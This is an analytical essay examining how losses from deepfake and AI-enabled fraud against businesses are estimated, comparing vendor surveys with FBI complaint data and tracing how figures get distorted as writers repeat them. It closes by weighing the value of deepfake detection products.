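The forecast depends heavily on the scenario chosen. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative result at about $22 billion. The headline numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Deloitte gives a growth rate of 32% a year, which would take losses from $12.3 billion to about $37 billion by 2027, but reaching $40 billion would require 34%.

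The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime of every kind in 2023 at $12.5 billion. Deloitte's starting figure for that year is almost the same, at $12.3 billion, so it must consist largely of fraud with no known connection to AI, though it is easy to misread as the cost of AI fraud alone.

So far, total losses have grown about as fast as Deloitte predicted. Growth of 32% a year would have produced $21.4 billion in losses in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But this is weak evidence about AI's effect, because reported losses grew faster than that between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. About 4% of the 2025 losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

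### Counts of fraud attempts

Deloitte's forecast article also cites a 700% rise in deepfake incidents at fintech firms in 2023, a figure from the identity verification company Sumsub. Sumsub's deepfake statistics are mainly shares and growth rates of the fraud attempts its software detects, and its widely quoted figures don't include losses per company from deepfakes.

Its competitor Shufti publishes similar data. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that Shufti projects a 495% increase in a year, also based on fraud attempts. If attempts rose from 100 to 595 and the software blocked all of them, customers would lose nothing to those attempts despite the 495% increase. A detection company may also record more attempts because its software has improved or it has more customers.

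### Losses reported to the FBI

Complaints to the FBI provide loss data from outside the fraud protection industry. In 2025 the bureau received 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, or about $39,900 per complaint. This average includes individuals, so it isn't comparable with a loss per company. Investment scams, which mostly target individuals, account for $632 million of the total.

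The closest category to executive impersonation is business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated accounts, phone calls or video meetings to obtain a money transfer. Only 135 complaints in this category mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints totaled $30.3 million, an average of about $224,000 each.

The $224,000 average is surprisingly close to the survey figures. But one large loss could skew it, since a loss the size of Arup's would make up most of the $30.3 million. The FBI's data and the surveys differ most in how many firms lost money.

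The FBI applies its AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. The label therefore covers chatbot-written messages as well as deepfakes, and may also include scams that merely promise profits from "AI trading". The bureau's breakdown by type of crime accounts for 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves $95 million unassigned. Businesses may have lost some of that money.

### Scaling up the IRONSCALES result

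If IRONSCALES's respondents were typical of US firms of their size, their losses should be visible in national data. Multiplying $154,000, the average over all firms surveyed, by the number of such firms gives a national total to compare with that data. Panel surveys are a poor basis for national estimates, but the comparison can still show whether a result is plausible.

Two counts bound the number of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau listed 4,889 firms with 1,500 to 9,999 employees in 2002, which is too low because the count is old and leaves out firms with 1,000 to 1,499 employees. Apollo's *2.3 million firms in the US with more than 5 employees* (2024), a chart of Census data, shows 19,688 firms with 500 or more employees in 2021, which is too high because it includes smaller and larger firms.

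| Number of firms | Implied yearly loss | Compared with the FBI's $30.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4,889 | about $750 million | 25 times |
| 19,688 | about $3.0 billion | 100 times |

The upper result roughly equals all business email compromise losses reported to the FBI in 2025, by victims of every size and with or without AI. A more generous comparison is with all AI-related losses outside investment fraud, about $261 million, although individuals suffered much of that. The survey still implies losses 3 to 12 times as large.

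The number of victims is just as hard to reconcile. With the lower count of firms, 55% would mean that about 2,700 companies lost money in one year and that about 1,600 of them lost more than $100,000. But the FBI received 135 complaints of AI-related business email compromise.

### What complaint data miss

The usual reply is that complaint data understate the problem, since many victims never report a fraud and others don't realise that AI was involved. Investment scams cost victims over $8 billion in 2025, and the FBI takes the much smaller AI-related sum as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

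Some groups try to correct for unreported losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that is over seven times the total reported to the FBI. The federation puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the reported sum. The same multiplier would raise the $30.3 million to about $215 million, less than a third of the lower total implied by IRONSCALES.

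Under-reporting alone could explain the gap only if companies reported 4% or less of their losses. This is possible, since businesses rarely report online crime to the police, but many of the crimes they don't report are probably minor. A firm that has just wired $280,000 to a fraudster has a good reason to contact the FBI quickly, because the bureau has a process for recovering such transfers.

The broad definition explains this gap better than failure to recognise AI does. A security manager may count a doctored email as a deepfake in a survey, while the finance department reports it to the FBI as ordinary email fraud. Failure to recognise AI can't explain much of the gap, because IRONSCALES's respondents believed that the fraud against them involved a deepfake or an AI voice, and their firms could have mentioned this in a complaint. Unrecognised AI could still put the true cost of AI-enabled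 fraud well above the FBI's figure, but neither source can show by how much.

### Tallies of known incidents

Some companies add up losses from individual deepfake cases instead. Resemble AI, a voice technology company, counted $200 million in losses for the first quarter of 2025, according to Security Magazine. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, combined data from Resemble and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Veriff reports that Surfshark found over $1.5 billion in losses worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, 57% of it from investment scams. These totals leave out cases that never became public and combine losses by companies and individuals, so they can't be used to calculate the loss per company.

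Fortune reports that deepfake fraud took $1.1 billion from "U.S. corporate accounts" in 2025, up from $360 million the year before. That is more than the FBI's total for all AI-related complaints, including those from individuals, and about 36 times its figure for AI-related business email compromise. Under-reporting might explain the difference, but the number may also come from a tally like Surfshark's, in which case much of the money probably belonged to individuals.

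## How the figures are used in arguments about AI misuse

People cite deepfake losses to argue that AI misuse already does serious harm, that the harm is growing, or that firms should buy protection. The figures often change as writers repeat them, and Regula's average of about $450,000 is the clearest example.

### From "each company" to "per incident"

Regula's headline gave an average loss "for each company". One early news article reported it as the average cost of a deepfake fraud "attempt", which would include attacks that failed. Adaptive Security's *AI Deepfake Business Impact* (2026) gave it as a loss "per incident" and stated that 92% of organisations had suffered such losses. The 92% comes from the sentence in Regula's release where the company probably confused deepfake losses with losses from identity fraud of every kind.

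Treating a firm's annual loss as the cost of a single fraud can greatly inflate an estimate. If a firm loses $450,000 to five frauds in a year, a risk manager who makes this mistake will budget $2.25 million for another five.

Adaptive Security, which sells staff training against deepfakes, switches units within a sentence, reporting a loss "per incident" for financial services and "per-company losses" for fintech and banking. It also credits Regula's survey with a total of over $200 million for the first quarter of 2025. Sapio ran that survey in August 2024, before that quarter began, and the $200 million matches Resemble AI's tally of known cases.

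*Deepfake statistics 2026*, by the payment security company Eftsure, relabels Regula's $230,000 figure for identity fraud in 2022 as "deepfake-related identity fraud" and reports a 96% increase in two years, although it warns readers on the same page not to blend two Gartner surveys that measure different things.

Veriff cites the result as "independent survey data". It names Sapio but not Regula, which paid for the survey and, like Veriff, sells identity verification. Veriff also takes the average as a sign that deepfake fraud is "low volume, high value", but a total per company can't show whether the losses came from a few large frauds or many small ones.

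### The untraced $500,000 and $680,000

Two higher figures circulate without a source. Intelligibberish's *Deepfake Fraud Goes Industrial* (2026) lists an average business loss of $500,000 per incident. Vonage's *That Video Message From Your Boss Might Actually Be a Deepfake* (2026) states that enterprises "reportedly" lose an average of $680,000 per voice fraud attack, about 32 times the roughly $21,000 implied by Modulate's survey, which asked about voice fraud directly.

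*The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper that promotes Proofly's deepfake detection software, gives both numbers, $500,000 per incident across all industries and $680,000 for large enterprises, again without a source. Much of the surrounding material matches Regula's survey. For example, the paper and Patishman both report that 51% of telecoms companies name reputational damage as their main concern and 38% of aviation companies name lost customers. The paper's averages for banking ($600,000) and fintech ($630,000) are also close to Regula's $603,000 for financial services and $637,000 for fintech.

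The most likely explanation for the $500,000 figure is that someone rounded up Regula's "nearly $450,000". The paper's summary gives losses as "approaching $500,000 per organization", and the main text changes this to $500,000 per incident. The figure could also come from the crypto release carried by HackerNoon, which says 37% of crypto companies lost more than $500,000 each. The $680,000 could be an average for large companies from Regula's full report, since neither the October release nor Patishman's article gives an average by company size. Both figures remain untraced.

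The paper states that all its statistics were checked against multiple sources, but it lists the Arup fraud twice, as two separate cases.

### Official reports and research papers

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has become more cautious about fraud data. Its first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), cited "recent data" that AI-enabled fraud was growing globally. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed the prevalence of deepfake financial fraud as a key evidence gap, and suggested that victims' reluctance to report fraud might contribute to the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions executives who sent millions to fraudsters, but gives no average loss in its passage on criminal uses of AI content. It states that systematic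 data on how common or severe such crimes are "is limited", which makes it hard to assess how much AI increases the overall risk.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) also gives no figure for money lost. It uses vendors' data only to show growth in attacks, such as the 783% increase that iProov reported for 2024 in injection attacks, which feed fake video into an identity check in place of the camera's picture. But the Forum's website also carries an opinion article by Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. The article, *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive*, cites the $200 million tally and Deloitte's $40 billion forecast to argue for better detection. A loss figure credited to "the World Economic Forum" may therefore come from a vendor.

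Central bank publications can also get the figures wrong. In *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, a Philadelphia Fed article, Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026) put the Hong Kong loss at $3.2 million. Their footnote cites a CNN report whose headline gives $25 million, which they appear to have read as Hong Kong dollars and converted to US dollars. The actual loss was HK$200 million, about eight times their figure. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the correct sum but describes the victim as a bank manager, perhaps through confusion with a separate $35 million fraud in the United Arab Emirates.

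To show the scale of the problem, Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of financial institutions experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2024. That figure includes fraud committed without AI. They also cite IBM's *How a new wave of deepfake-driven cyber crime targets businesses* on criminals' use of deepfakes in live calls. That article puts the expected global cost of deepfake fraud in 2024 at $1 trillion, nearly 48 times all the internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's data mostly cover the United States, but that hardly explains the gap.

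Other researchers use totals for fraud in general. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites an estimate that online scams and cyber-enabled fraud cost the UK economy £14.7 billion a year. Its example of AI content that could defraud people is a fake story about the arrest of Martin Lewis, a well-known financial expert. Such totals show how much fraud AI could affect, but they don't measure how much fraud it has added.

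### The claim of serious harm

To show that deepfake fraud already does serious economic harm, one needs to know how often firms lose money to it as well as how much they lose. A firm's expected yearly loss is the chance that it loses money in a year multiplied by the average loss among firms that do. Most of the headline figures cover only the average loss.

Estimates of how often businesses face deepfake attacks vary widely. Eftsure cites one survey in which 10% of executives had faced deepfake threats and another in which 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the past 12 months. If each affected firm lost $450,000, the average loss across all firms would be $45,000 at the first rate and $279,000 at the second. Even the lower figure could be far too high, because many attacks cause no financial loss.

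The FBI's data are a better basis than Regula's average for arguing that AI fraud matters. Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, which is serious harm by any ordinary standard.

In the Fortune commentary that gives $1.1 billion in US corporate losses, James Richardson, who advises lawyers on communications, urges companies to rehearse their response to a deepfake of their chief executive. A rehearsal costs little, so one fraud like Arup's could justify it even if the $1.1 billion figure is wrong.

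### What criminals would have stolen without AI

When criminals steal money with a deepfake, AI may not have caused the whole loss. Suppose they take $10 million with cloned voices but would have taken $8 million from the same firms by email. AI then accounts for $2 million of the loss. Victims know how much they lost, but they can only guess how much of it was due to AI.

Very large impersonation frauds predate deepfakes. *Small models, big threats* (2026) includes the case of Ubiquiti, a network equipment maker that lost over $46 million to deceptive emails in 2015, more than Arup lost.

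Ordinary business email compromise offers a rough comparison. The FBI received about 21,500 complaints about it in 2023, with losses of $2.9 billion, or roughly $135,000 per complaint. The 135 AI-related complaints in 2025 averaged about $224,000, two-thirds more, but a single loss of about $12 million would explain the whole difference. Criminals may also reserve deepfakes for their richest targets, who would have lost more even without a deepfake.

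The usual reply is that AI can do harm without raising the loss per case, by increasing the number of attacks or their success rate. Total losses are the product of all three:

total loss = attempts × success rate × average loss per successful attack

If criminals make 1,000 attempts, succeed in 1% of them and take an average of $135,000 each time, they take $1.35 million in total. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, they take $5.4 million, although the average loss hasn't changed. Comparing average losses therefore can't settle whether AI has increased the total amount that criminals take.

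Reported losses from business email compromise were $2.9 billion in 2023 and roughly $3 billion in 2025, while voice cloning and video generation improved quickly. If AI had greatly increased attempts or success rates, losses should have risen more. AI may still have added to them, because firms' defences probably improved too and losses might otherwise have fallen. But the near-flat total is evidence against a large effect on this type of fraud so far. It is weak evidence about investment scams, where reported AI-related losses are much larger.

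### The claim that harm grows as models improve

Regula's rise from $230,000 to $450,000 does not show a trend because the two figures are not measurements of the same thing. Fortune's figures, which rise from $360 million to $1.1 billion, may be comparable, but readers cannot confirm that without a source.

According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a raw count of incidents mixes together people's willingness to report, the scale of AI use, and the harm done per use. The paper's method is to define the question precisely, then estimate total harm and exposure (the opportunity for harm) in two periods. If harm grows faster than exposure, each use has become more harmful.

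If deepfake calls to finance departments triple in a year and the losses double, total harm grows but the loss per call falls by a third. Mengesha and colleagues would class this as "mitigating", a sign that safeguards may be working, while a vendor could report a 200% surge in attacks.

They also advise analysts to give no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. Estimates of deepfake losses at US firms come close to that limit, because the upper result from scaling up the IRONSCALES survey is about 100 times the FBI's figure.

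The FBI first reported AI-related fraud as a separate category in its 2025 data, as Veriff notes, so its 2026 data should allow the first year-on-year comparison. But part of any increase could come from victims suspecting AI and mentioning it more often.

A real increase in losses could also have causes other than better models. Jagtiani and colleagues cite faster payments, which leave less time to check a request. They also report that only 22% of organisations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payments fraud in 2024, down from 41% in 2023. When firms recover less, their net losses rise even if criminals steal the same amount.

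Fraud losses can also fall while AI models improve. In the UK, losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending money themselves, fell by 2% in 2024, and the number of cases fell by 20%. The average loss per case therefore rose by more than a fifth, so a writer who quoted only that average could make it look as if the problem had grown. These figures cover fraud with and without AI, so AI-enabled cases may have increased even though the total fell.

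Evidence about the tools is more direct, but it concerns what they can do rather than what businesses lose. The World Economic Forum's researchers reviewed the public documentation of 17 face-swapping tools, without testing them, and found that five could swap faces in real time and that three of those could feed the result into a live identity check. They concluded that current tools had limited ability to defeat advanced checks but that this could soon change.

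### The claim that detection pays for itself

Vendors often follow a loss figure with a recommendation to buy detection. In Regula's release, the company's technology chief, Ihar Kliashchou, recommends checking that a real face and a physical document are in front of the camera, which "can significantly decrease" the chance of falling victim. To work out whether a product is worth its price, a buyer needs to know by how much:

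yearly saving = expected yearly loss × share of loss prevented − yearly cost of the product

If the expected loss is $279,000, a product that costs $100,000 a year, including staff time, must prevent 36% of losses to break even. If the expected loss is $45,000, the product can't pay for itself even if it stops every fraud. Both expected losses come from the same $450,000 average and differ only in how common deepfake fraud is assumed to be.

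A detector's accuracy in the lab is a poor guide to the share of losses it prevents. Adaptive Security says commercial detectors are 50% to 65% accurate on real-world, compressed media, compared with claims of over 90% in the lab. On an even mix of real and fake recordings, 50% is no better than guessing. Adaptive Security sells training, so it has a reason to play down detectors. But Colman, who sells detection, also reports that accuracy drops by 45% to 50% outside the lab, and gives rates of 94% to 96% for newer systems under optimal conditions.

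Even the higher rates can produce many false alarms when fakes are rare. If a firm holds 10,000 video calls a year and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, staff must deal with about 500 false alarms, perhaps to catch one fake.

A detector must also check the channel that the fraud uses. Software that checks new bank customers would not have stopped the transfers at Arup, which followed a video call. A firm may be able to prevent the same loss more cheaply, for instance by having staff call the executive back on a known number before sending money. Jagtiani and colleagues argue that slowing suspicious payments could prevent more losses than perfect real-time prediction. Their example is a hypothetical bank, so this too is unproven, but a buyer should compare a detector with such controls as well as with doing nothing.
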